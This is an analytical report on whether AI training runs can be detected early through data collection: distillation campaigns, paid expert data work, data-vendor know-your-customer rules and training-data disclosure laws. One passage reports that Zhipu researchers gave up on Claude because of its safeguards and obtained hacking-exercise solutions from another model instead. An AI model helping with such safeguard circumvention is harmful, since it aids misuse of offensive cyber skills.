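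Intermediaries still make it hard to measure how much data each company collects. When Anthropic banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic moved to another, and some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who attributed every account in a proxy network to one company would have overcounted that company's requests. SenseTime's purchases could lead to an undercount, because the provider would have seen only the original customers' conversations. Anthropic can count only the campaigns it detects, and no one knows how many it misses.

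### Before or after the model appeared

In at least two cases, Anthropic noticed a campaign before the resulting model came out. It detected MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training the model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A jump in queries may therefore reflect the provider's release schedule more than the collector's.

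Anthropic also identified a campaign that Zhipu ran before releasing GLM 5.3. Zhipu's researchers had turned public data on software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises. They tried Claude Fable 5, gave up because of its safeguards, and collected solutions from another American company's model, using Claude Opus 4.6 as a grader. Prompts like these are unusually good evidence of the abilities a developer wants, which a crawl or a change of terms would not reveal. A lack of such prompts would prove less, because Anthropic says it found in its own experiments that distilling general reasoning can help a model towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the exchanges hardly mention those subjects.

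In both cases, only Anthropic had the warning at first. Its February post describes MiniMax's campaign up to the model's launch, so the public read about it only after the launch.

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026, and within a week the White House's science adviser accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a Russian-language report, adds that K3 sometimes identified itself as Claude, and that a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found that it did so in a significant share of answers. No one could run that test before K3 existed, and the result does not prove distillation, because a model can also pick up the name from Claude's answers on the public web.

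Anthropic published its documentation for Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3 came out. If Moonshot could not query Fable 5 before then, it had too little time to pre-train a model of K3's size on the answers, but enough for post-training, which took the K2-Horizon team about two weeks. Anyone who spotted the queries would have learned that a release was near, but probably only after the pre-training run had ended.

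### The accused, and the accusers' interests

China's government has replied more fully than the companies. On 27 July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as lacking any evidence and said that many American companies distil Chinese models. It also cited the short interval between American and Chinese releases as a sign of independent work, though rapid distillation could produce the same interval. In September, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry threatened countermeasures and called distillation a common and neutral technique, which is not a denial that a particular company used it.

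Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer questions from the Associated Press. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who attributed the claims about Alibaba to anxiety over American technological dominance. Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later.

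The accusers compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic loses business to cheaper Chinese models, and its February post used the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* adds that the same American companies have been widely accused of training on others' data without permission. Anthropic has published counts and descriptions of methods, but not the logs that would let outsiders check them. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw the same lack of checkable evidence in the government's case.

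Anthropic's claims have some corroboration. OpenAI made similar claims about DeepSeek in a letter to Congress in February, and Google has documented attempts to extract Gemini's abilities, according to Just Security, but both companies have the same interest as Anthropic. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies, but some of its dates cannot be right. It lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, partly to train a model that DeepSeek had released at the start of 2025. It also states that Moonshot took significant amounts of Fable 5 data for K3, but Anthropic's report from the same month mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, an attempt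 by Zhipu on Fable.

The number and detail of the accounts make it reasonable to believe that large campaigns took place. The evidence for their dates and their links to particular models is much weaker, and an early warning depends on both.

### Sharing the evidence

One provider may see only part of a campaign. Anthropic saw Zhipu's requests for grading, while another company received most of the requests for solutions. Anthropic says it passes technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. The Insider reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about copying attempts. A White House memorandum of 23 April called for more sharing between companies and the government. A paper from Fudan University in Shanghai describes this as an escalation of technology controls.

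The security agencies want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their records. They suggest looking for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and for subscriptions with far heavier use than is normal for their price. These signs identify heavy automated use, which many honest businesses also produce, so someone would still have to read prompts to establish the purpose. Reading them can expose private information, since some of the conversations Anthropic examined contained names, email addresses and company data from users of other companies' models.

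The companies set up this sharing to stop copying. To forecast training runs, a regulator would need to know each campaign's first and last dates and the abilities it targeted, all while the campaign was still going on.

### The two signals compared

A change of terms is public and issued in the company's name, so it is easy to attribute. Distillation leaves far more detailed records, but a competitor holds them, and outsiders cannot repeat the investigation needed to link them to a company. When a developer uses its own users' data, it keeps almost all the evidence to itself, except what it must give a privacy authority.

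The lead times also differ. Meta gave its second notice six weeks before it could use the posts, and the DPC had known of the plan for over a year, but neither interval is known to have ended with a training run. Distillation probably happens closer to a model's release, so it is a poor warning of pre-training but a better warning of new abilities. A regulator could use that warning to ask for tests before the release.

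Distillation from open models would escape both kinds of monitoring. The security agencies list GPT-oss-20b, whose parameters OpenAI has published, among the models that Moonshot distilled. A developer can run such a model on its own computers, so OpenAI would have no record of the queries. The same is true of American companies that distil Chinese open models, as Beijing says many do.

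## Crowdsourced and paid data work

The web records some skills poorly. A finished spreadsheet shows the figures a banker chose but seldom why, so a developer that wants a model to do such work often pays bankers to do it and explain each step. The developer usually finds them through another company, so more outsiders learn about this kind of data collection than about a developer's use of its own users' data.

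### Who does the work

Some contributors are volunteers. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of Galaxy Zoo, which in 2007 began asking the public to classify galaxies. The volunteers' answers later helped train models that classify galaxies automatically. Such a campaign has to explain its task publicly to attract volunteers, so very little about it is hidden.

On sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, workers earn small sums for short tasks like labelling a picture. Labelling firms such as Scale AI organise similar work in larger volumes and check the results. Newer networks hire experts. The best known, Mercor, started in 2023 as a recruitment service and now supplies lawyers, doctors and engineers to AI developers. Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), a Ukrainian-language report, put Mercor's workforce at more than 30,000 contractors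 in February. Tasks in the industry range from Japanese tutoring to explaining internet memes for xAI's Grok.

Another group of companies builds practice tasks for reinforcement learning, often set in copies of websites or office programs. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) counts more than 35 of these companies, most with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people in the trade for the research organisation Epoch AI, and report that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack can cost around $300,000.

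### The market in 2026

Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from developers of general AI models. These figures come from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of an article in The Information that was based on a financial document. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and newer laboratories such as Thinking Machines Lab.

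Mercor's chief executive gave a larger figure, an annual rate of $2 billion, while he was looking for investors. That figure extrapolates recent revenue to a full year, whereas the actual half-year total implies about $1.2 billion a year. Dina (2026) cautions in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that the revenue is gross. Contractors receive 60 to 70 per cent of it, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. In November Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026)).

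Kourabi and Patel, whose firm sells research on the AI industry, believe that Mercor's rival Surge takes in close to $1 billion a year. Estimates of what a single developer spends vary widely. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on practice tasks over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the venture capital firm Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions a year on tasks in coding and computer use. The first figure is for spending under discussion, and the second covers fewer subjects. But the two differ by a factor of at least ten, so an outsider should not rely on either to judge how much training Anthropic is preparing.

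Growth in the whole market is also a weak sign of a large training run. Mercor was paying contractors more than $1.5 million a day according to the February report, and more than $4 million a day by July. A regulator tracking those payments would have seen them nearly triple without learning whose models the work was for. Some of the growth came from ordinary companies building models for their own products.

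### What an order reveals

A developer that pays people to produce data has to specify the skills it needs, whereas a web crawler collects pages on every subject. Recruitment advertisements list the profession, the experience required and often the pay, and the people hired see the instructions and the questions. Because experts are expensive, a developer that hires a hundred of them probably has a definite use for their work.

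AI developers seem to think that their orders for data work reveal their plans. Scale AI once worked for most of the large laboratories, and Kourabi and Patel put its 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion. After Meta bought a large stake in Scale in 2025, several of Meta's competitors mostly stopped using it. Kourabi and Patel think these companies wanted to keep Meta from seeing which data they wanted most. If so, they gave up a major supplier to protect that information, which is stronger evidence that the orders are revealing than an outsider's argument would be.

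But an observer can infer little about the size of a run from an order. Mechanize, which makes practice tasks, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during reinforcement learning. At that rate, a developer would spend $24 million on computing for 10,000 tasks. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, so that would be little more than a thousandth of the company's research computing budget. Months before a release, the observer could learn from the order which ability the developer wants, but not the scale of the model.

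### Bankers at OpenAI

*OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, October 2025) reported that more than 100 former investment bankers were writing prompts and building financial models for OpenAI at $150 an hour. Bloomberg had learned of the project, code-named Mercury, from documents. The Decoder's *Bloomberg* adds that outside vendors did the recruiting.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 51 days after the report. *Introducing GPT-5.2* gives the model an average score of 68.4 per cent on OpenAI's own test of junior bankers' spreadsheet work, up from 59.1 for GPT-5.1. The test included modelling a leveraged buyout (the purchase of a company mostly with borrowed money), a task Mercury's recruits knew well. The skill tested and the timing are consistent with Mercury's data having contributed, but no public evidence shows that it caused the improvement.

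Even so, Mercury would have been a poor warning of a large pre-training run. Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model, GPT-4o. If they are right, the bankers' work went into post-training, and a regulator who expected a new pre-training run would have been wrong.

The skill also spread beyond OpenAI. Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analysts* ranks ten models from six developers on 100 banking tasks as of September 2026. The models score between 66.4 and 73.2 per cent, with one of Google's first. Mercor sells training data to several of these developers, so it has an interest in how the test looks, but the scores are close enough to show that all six developers have the skill. Someone who knew only about Mercury would have predicted it at OpenAI and missed it at the other five.

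Bankers also test existing models. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready for client* reports that bankers rated only 16 per cent of GPT-5.4's outputs a useful starting point. This exercise involved about five times as many bankers as Mercury, so a monitor that counted recruits would have treated it as the stronger sign of training, even though its purpose was evaluation.

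### Leaks from labelling firms

In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI had kept project documents for Meta, Google and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open. One project was meant to improve the conversation of xAI's model. Outsiders could read the project instructions, which offered much more information than a job advertisement. But the report came only about two weeks before xAI released Grok 4, too late to be much use as a warning. The project's aim was also weak evidence of a large training run, since every chatbot developer wants better conversation.

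Most outsiders learned from Mercor's security breach in late March 2026 who its customers were, but not what they had bought. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI and Anthropic remained customers. Mercor said its own investigation had found "very limited" effects on customer and contractor data.

Meta released its Muse Spark model on 8 April, when most of the paid work for it must already have been finished. Muse Spark 1.3 was fifth in Mercor's banking ranking in September, less than four points behind the leader, although an analyst might have expected the suspension to leave Meta's later models short of expert data. Meta may have used other suppliers, its own staff or material it already had, which an analyst could not have inferred from the loss of one vendor.

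### Filming everyday tasks for robots

Robot developers need records of movement, which text does not supply. Some pay people to wear cameras while they cook, clean or fold laundry. This kind of collection is hard to hide at scale because many households have to know about it.

In September 2025 the American company Figure announced a plan to gather video of people's everyday behaviour with Brookfield, a property owner with more than 100,000 homes. The announcement also described a robot that had learned to navigate a room from human video alone. Outsiders therefore learned of the method only when it had already produced a result, but they learned of the larger collection before most of it could have taken place. Figure introduced Helix 02, a new version of its control model, in January 2026. Nothing public shows how much of its training data came from the Brookfield homes, and the number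 of homes did not indicate how much computation Figure would use.

Of these cases, only Figure's filming and Mercury alerted outsiders to a particular ability before a model that plausibly matched it appeared. Figure chose to publish its plan, and Mercury became known because someone showed documents to a journalist. A regulator can't count on either kind of disclosure happening again.

### What hides the signal

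Workers may not know which developer they are working for if the project has a code name, and a confidentiality agreement may stop them from saying if they do. When a vendor recruits under its own name, its public advertisement doesn't identify the developer. The vendor may also know little about the purpose of the work. A founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers used the company's environments for reinforcement learning as opposed to producing worked examples.

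The same tasks can train a model or test one. An employee of a company that builds them told Barber and Denain that orders for reinforcement learning outnumber orders for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. On that estimate, 91 to 95 per cent of these orders are for training. But the ratio comes from one seller and doesn't apply to work by experts who mark answers.

Developers can also do without vendors. OpenAI is building its own team for human data, and xAI has hired tutors directly from the start. Barber and Denain list confidentiality and saving the vendor's margin among the reasons for this shift. Direct hiring leaves no vendor records, but it can make attribution easier if the developer advertises under its own name. Google already owns programs such as Sheets and Docs and sees how people use them, so it has less need to buy copies.

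Some practice tasks require no recruiting. DeepSeek took 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, the software-sharing site, to train V3.2, according to Kourabi and Patel. They add that developers reuse purchased website copies for later models, so the date of a purchase may not indicate much about when a run takes place.

Data work in biology is the hardest for outsiders to interpret. A developer might hire virologists to make its model a better laboratory assistant, to test whether it could help someone build a weapon, or to write examples for a filter that blocks dangerous requests. All three projects need people with similar knowledge, and the last two need them to think about dangerous questions. The experts' instructions would help to distinguish the projects, since correcting a protocol teaches a model something different from marking it as forbidden. Even then, a developer could use the same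 marked answers to train a model to refuse or, by reversing the scores, to comply. A regulator that treated every search for biology experts as a threat would therefore burden some of the work that makes models safer.

Developers are unlikely to disclose details of their paid data work voluntarily. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose, including where they get newly created human data and what instructions they give the workers. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

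### A know-your-customer rule for data vendors

Hausenloy and colleagues would put the duty to identify buyers on the vendors, a group in which they include Scale AI and Surge as well as picture agencies and data marketplaces. Their rule would work in four steps:

1. A regulator sets a threshold for the size of a transaction, according to risk. Certain types of data can also trigger the rule.
2. A customer whose purchase exceeds the threshold has to provide identification.
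3. The vendor checks the identity against an independent source and keeps a secure record of the customer and the transaction.
4. The government receives the identity of developers that request certain datasets.

The last step appears in the paper's summary of the policy, but the detailed version describes verifying customers and keeping records. The difference matters for an early warning because officials wouldn't see a vendor's records until they asked for them. The proposal's separate duty to report datasets could also cover details of transactions, so a regulator could use the two duties together to learn who bought what.

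Hausenloy and colleagues do not suggest a threshold, and choosing one is difficult. An order of 10,000 practice tasks averaging 5,000 tokens each comes to 50 million tokens, or about 200 megabytes. A threshold based on data volume would miss this order unless it were low enough to catch trivial purchases. A threshold based on spending would work better, because the same order would cost $2 million to $20 million at the usual prices. But it would also catch much of the ordinary trade, since contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter.

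The rule would need broader wording to cover expert work properly. Hausenloy and colleagues write about purchases of data, and a contract for a banker's time may not count as one. A developer that hires its own experts buys nothing from a vendor, and when volunteers do the work, there is no customer to identify. If the customer is an intermediary, the vendor would also have to ask who will end up using the work.

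### Lessons from banks and chemical sellers

The US Bank Secrecy Act, which Hausenloy and colleagues take as a model, requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not anything seems wrong, and to report separately any activity they find suspicious. A requirement to report data purchases above a threshold would resemble the cash requirement.

European rules on explosives precursors rely more on the seller's judgement. These are chemicals, such as concentrated hydrogen peroxide, that have ordinary uses but can also go into bombs. Sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Warning signs include a customer who cannot explain the intended use or who wants an unusual quantity. Data vendors often know less than chemical sellers about what a normal customer does with the product, and a large order for an unfamiliar skill may be a legitimate sale.

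Evidence from banking suggests that reports based on suspicion produce many false alarms. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 banks and found that in 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4 per cent of reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly one follow-up for every 600 alerts.

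The institute's members would like lighter duties, so they have a reason to publish low figures. A report that prompts no call to the bank may still help an investigator who finds it in a database years later. But Europol, the EU's police agency, similarly found in 2017 that authorities in Europe investigated only about 10 per cent of suspicious transaction reports further.

Data vendors would produce far fewer reports than banks. If each of 35 companies that build practice tasks had three customers and signed a new contract with each of them every quarter, they would produce 420 reports a year in total. Labelling firms and expert networks would add more, but a small office could still read them all. Most would name the same few developers, already known to be training models. Only a few reports would be useful, such as those showing a large purchase by an unknown buyer or a known developer's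 first order in a sensitive subject.

An American rule requiring data suppliers to report their customers to Washington might also reveal something about Chinese developers, which American regulators otherwise have little power to question. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor planned an office in Asia partly to win Chinese model developers as customers. But Chinese investors are already trying to build cheaper local suppliers, and the rule would give Chinese developers another reason to use them.

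## What regulators can obtain, and when it reaches them

A know-your-customer rule for data vendors would need new legislation. Several laws already require AI developers to report on their models, and some of those reports cover data. Whether a report can serve as a warning depends on its timing as well as its contents. The table lists the main channels, including one that no longer exists.

| Channel | Who reports | Information about data | When it arrives |
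|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice of a very large model | Developers whose model will reach 10²⁵ FLOP | None required | Within two weeks of knowing, possibly before training |
| EU technical documentation | Developers of general-purpose models, on request | Sources, amount, methods of collection and filtering | Usually after training |
| EU public summary | Developers of general-purpose models | Types of source, rough size, main websites, crawler names and dates | By release |
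| EU formal information request | Any such developer that the Commission chooses | Whatever the Commission needs to check compliance | So far, after release |
| US executive order (2023 to 2025) | Companies planning runs above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological sequence data | Only whether the data is mainly biological | Before and during training |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI for the public | Sources, rough size, collection period, date of first use | By release |
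| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | None | By release, with some risk summaries every three months |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | None | Mostly at release or after an incident |
| China's generative AI rules | Providers of services to the public | Source, scale, type, labelling rules | Usually after training |
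| Data breach report | The company that held the personal data | Number of people and records | Within 72 hours of discovery, possibly before training |

Regulators can get information before training starts only through the EU notice, breach reports and, until it was revoked, the American order. The notice and the order mainly cover computation, while breach reports cover the people whose data was taken. Regulators usually get the most detailed information about training data after the model is finished.

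### Europe's notice of very large models

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees these developers. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

Developers have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. One of these duties, according to the European Commission's published Q&A, is to notify the Commission of such models. Under Article 52, the developer must do so within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of knowing that it will.

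Companies have to reserve chips long before a large run, so they usually know in advance roughly how much computation it will use. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, they should estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins. The total includes the computation a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, a kind of preparation that outsiders cannot see.

A developer that plans a run well above the threshold should therefore notify the Commission around the time training starts, and sometimes earlier. But the notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so it can give a FLOP estimate without mentioning data. A developer that doesn't plan to offer the model in the EU does not have to notify the Commission.

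Some important models also stay below the threshold, or cross it only late in training. By the 6ND estimate, pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Another 3 per cent would have put it over the threshold, and post-training could easily add that much. A developer in that position might not know that a notice was due until pre-training was over.

### Europe's records of training data

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. It must cover where the training data came from, how the developer obtained and filtered it, how many data points it contains, and how much computation and time the training took. With these figures for a company's last model, the Office could estimate how much more data the company would need for a larger one.

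The public learns less. Article 53 of the Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, following a template that the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline". The template has sections for general information about the model, a list of data sources, and how the developer processed the data. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that copyright owners will get descriptions of public and private datasets and a list of all the large public ones.

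A developer only has to report the amount of text as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. Under the 20:1 rule, the ends of the middle range correspond to runs of 3 × 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred-million-fold difference. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens and a dataset three times as large would both fall in the top range.

The entries on crawling are more useful. A developer has to name its crawlers, give the months in which they collected the data and list the sites that supplied the most. An analyst could then compare past surges in crawler traffic with the models trained on the data, which is not possible from release dates alone. That would help interpret the next surge, but the summary is due only when the model goes on the market. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI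 Training Data*, a developer that trains a released model further must update the summary every six months, or sooner if there is a material change.

### The Commission's first formal requests

The Commission used its enforcement powers to demand information less than a month after gaining them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August 2026, but Borak (2026) had reported them three days earlier in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

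Some requests concerned safety, security and the monitoring of models already on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These companies had to provide the summaries and explain how they were complying with copyright law.

The Commission has not published a list of recipients. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told European news agencies the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. The Commission was still reviewing replies on 11 October, according to عرب 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Arabic-language report also stressed that a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

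More than 30 summaries were still missing a year after the duty began, which is a poor record for voluntary compliance. However, the number doesn't show how many companies were late, because models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The replies could still help with an early warning, because they may show how much data each company already holds for its next run.

The legal basis for the requests is Article 91, which lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. Companies that ignore a request or give misleading answers risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

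The Commission's power to ask about a model that does not yet exist is less certain. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and it defines a provider partly as someone who places a model on the market, so a company could plausibly challenge a demand for its training plans. But the duty to notify can arise before release, and Virkkunen has said the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

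The AI Office also prefers to begin informally, with a "technical compliance dialogue", and to hold its formal powers in reserve, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Its staff is small for the job, with 40 of its 140 people working on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). An informal talk before a run could give officials more time than a formal request after it, but only if the company is willing.

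### What American laws require

The executive order of October 2023 came closest to giving regulators advance warning. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial readiness, to require companies to report on planned training as well as runs under way. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports on activities planned for the next six months, but it had not adopted the rule when Trump revoked the order four months later.

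The order required almost nothing about data. Its lower threshold for biological models was a partial exception, because a company had to classify its data to know which threshold applied. A regulator would have learned that a biological model was coming, but not whether its data included dangerous viruses.

California has one law on training data and another on the largest models. The data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI for the public must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and any copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. They must also state when the data was collected, whether collection is continuing, and when they first used each dataset. Regulators would need these dates for an early warning, but developers publish them when they release the system, after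 training.

The law on large models, SB 53, took effect on the same day. It covers developers that have trained or started to train a model and have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. A developer's duties can therefore begin when the training run starts, but it doesn't have to announce the start. The largest companies must publish a safety framework, and all covered developers must publish a report with each new model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. The largest companies also give the state a summary of risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries could reveal a powerful model before its release, though probably not before its training.

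New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same approach. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days, and requires large developers to register with the state. Officials would know from the register whom to ask, but neither it nor the incident reports would cover the collection of training data.

### The lawsuit against California's data law

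xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, summarise its two constitutional objections. xAI argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by making it give up trade secrets, and the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. Its complaint calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would show competitors how xAI trains its models. It adds that the state never made clear how consumers would benefit.

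California's defence rests largely on the wording of the law, which requires only a high-level summary. A company can describe its data in general terms without revealing trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had described its secrets too generally.

xAI's objection is stronger for a detailed disclosure than for the summary that California requires. A list of data suppliers could help a competitor, as developers evidently believed when they left Scale AI to keep their orders from Meta. But the more general a summary is, the less it can help a regulator. California's best argument in court is therefore also a reason not to expect much warning from the law.

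A confidential report to a regulator would avoid much of this conflict, since competitors would not see it and the company would not have to make a public statement. The report would still need legal protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets filed with a regulator can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it promises secrecy and then discloses them.

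Free speech law also makes it easier to require companies to report facts, such as a token count or a start date, than opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech, because the reports would have forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects.

### China's rules and statistics

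China's rules on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, give officials unusually direct access to information about data. Providers must use training data from lawful sources. If people label the data, the provider must write clear rules for them, train them and check samples of their work. During an inspection, a provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, as well as its labelling rules and algorithms. The European equivalent is the technical documentation, but China's rules make it clearer that officials may ask for the amount of data.

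Chinese regulators also learn about models late. The rules apply to services offered to the public in China and exclude research that has not led to such a service. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch, but by then it has already trained the model. National standards that took effect in November 2025 add detailed security requirements for training data and labelling, but do not require providers to announce a training run.

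In August 2025 the head of China's National Data Administration reported that the country had built more than 35,000 high-quality datasets totaling over 400 petabytes. That is about 5,500 times the text needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP run under the 20:1 rule, though much of the data is presumably not text. A national total like this can guide industrial policy, but it doesn't reveal any one developer's purchases, because even a tenfold increase in one company's text would barely change it.

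### When scraping counts as a data breach

A company may have to tell a regulator when a scraper takes personal data from its website, even if it doesn't know who took the data. Under the GDPR, a personal data breach includes any breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration, disclosure or unauthorised viewing of personal data. The company responsible for the data must report a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

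Copying pages that a site deliberately shows to everyone may not meet this definition. The case for reporting is stronger if the scraper bypassed a technical barrier or combined features of the site to get details that people had not made public. In August 2023, twelve data protection authorities, including those of Britain, Canada and Australia, said that mass scraping of personal information can be a reportable breach in many jurisdictions.

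A GDPR report describes what happened, the likely consequences and what the company has done about them. If possible, it also gives approximate numbers of people and records, which could quickly reveal the scale of one collection. But the company doesn't have to report who scraped the data or why, and it may not know.

Discovery can also come late. Scrapers used Facebook's friend-finding tools to collect the details of about 533 million users. Facebook says this happened before September 2019, but it became widely known only in April 2021, when someone posted the data online. No evidence connects the collection to AI training, but a developer that had gathered text this way would have had at least 19 months to use it. Breach reports would also miss collections with no personal data, such as computer code or virus sequences.

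### What developers disclose now

Companies publicly disclose least about the subjects that matter most for a warning. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues found that the 13 companies they assessed met, on average, 31 per cent of the requirements on how they acquired data, 15 per cent on the properties of the data and 26 per cent on computation.

IBM scored 100 per cent on all three, so these averages make most of the industry look better than it is. Without IBM, the average for data properties falls to about 8 per cent. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored zero in that category. Only Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed the size of their datasets. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, and only IBM and Writer disclosed the computation used for their final training run.

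The gap is widest for the companies a monitor would most want to understand. OpenAI scored 8 per cent on data acquisition and Anthropic scored 25 per cent, and both scored zero on data properties and computation. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about computation for the models thought to have used the most. They suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure about data, and that companies treat their computing resources as a competitive advantage. IBM showed that a company can answer all these questions, but its models are much smaller than the leading ones, so it had less to lose by disclosing.

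Disclosure can also decline as a company's models improve. In their October 2026 audit, Islam and Zaman gave 41 releases an average of 8.9 points out of 24 for information about pre-training. In 24 comparisons of one release with the next in its family, the score fell 11 times and rose six times. DeepSeek's score fell from six for its early models to three for V4-Flash. The audit credited whatever was available at the time of assessment, so older models may have had longer to accumulate documentation. Still, a regulator shouldn't assume a company will keep publishing a figure because it did so last time.

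### Why published information falls short

Shen and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, argue that data disclosure laws have three gaps. The specification gap is the difference between a law's aim and the information it requires. The enforcement gap arises when no one ensures that companies comply or that their statements are true. The impact gap remains if accurate information doesn't change what companies do.

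All three affect an early warning, and the first is specification. California's legislators intended AB 2013 to help consumers, and its supporters also hoped it would ease disputes over privacy and copyright. During the bill's passage, opponents got "a description" of the datasets changed to "a high-level summary", and exact counts changed to ranges. An analyst who estimates computation from data needs the exact count, although a consumer may lose little from a range.

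Companies' first statements under the law show how little information it can produce. OpenAI posted a short document listing public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google wrote one brief statement for services ranging from advertising to Gemini. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every requirement. But a statement as general as OpenAI's would fit almost any large model, so an outsider could not use it to tell an ordinary training run from an exceptional one.

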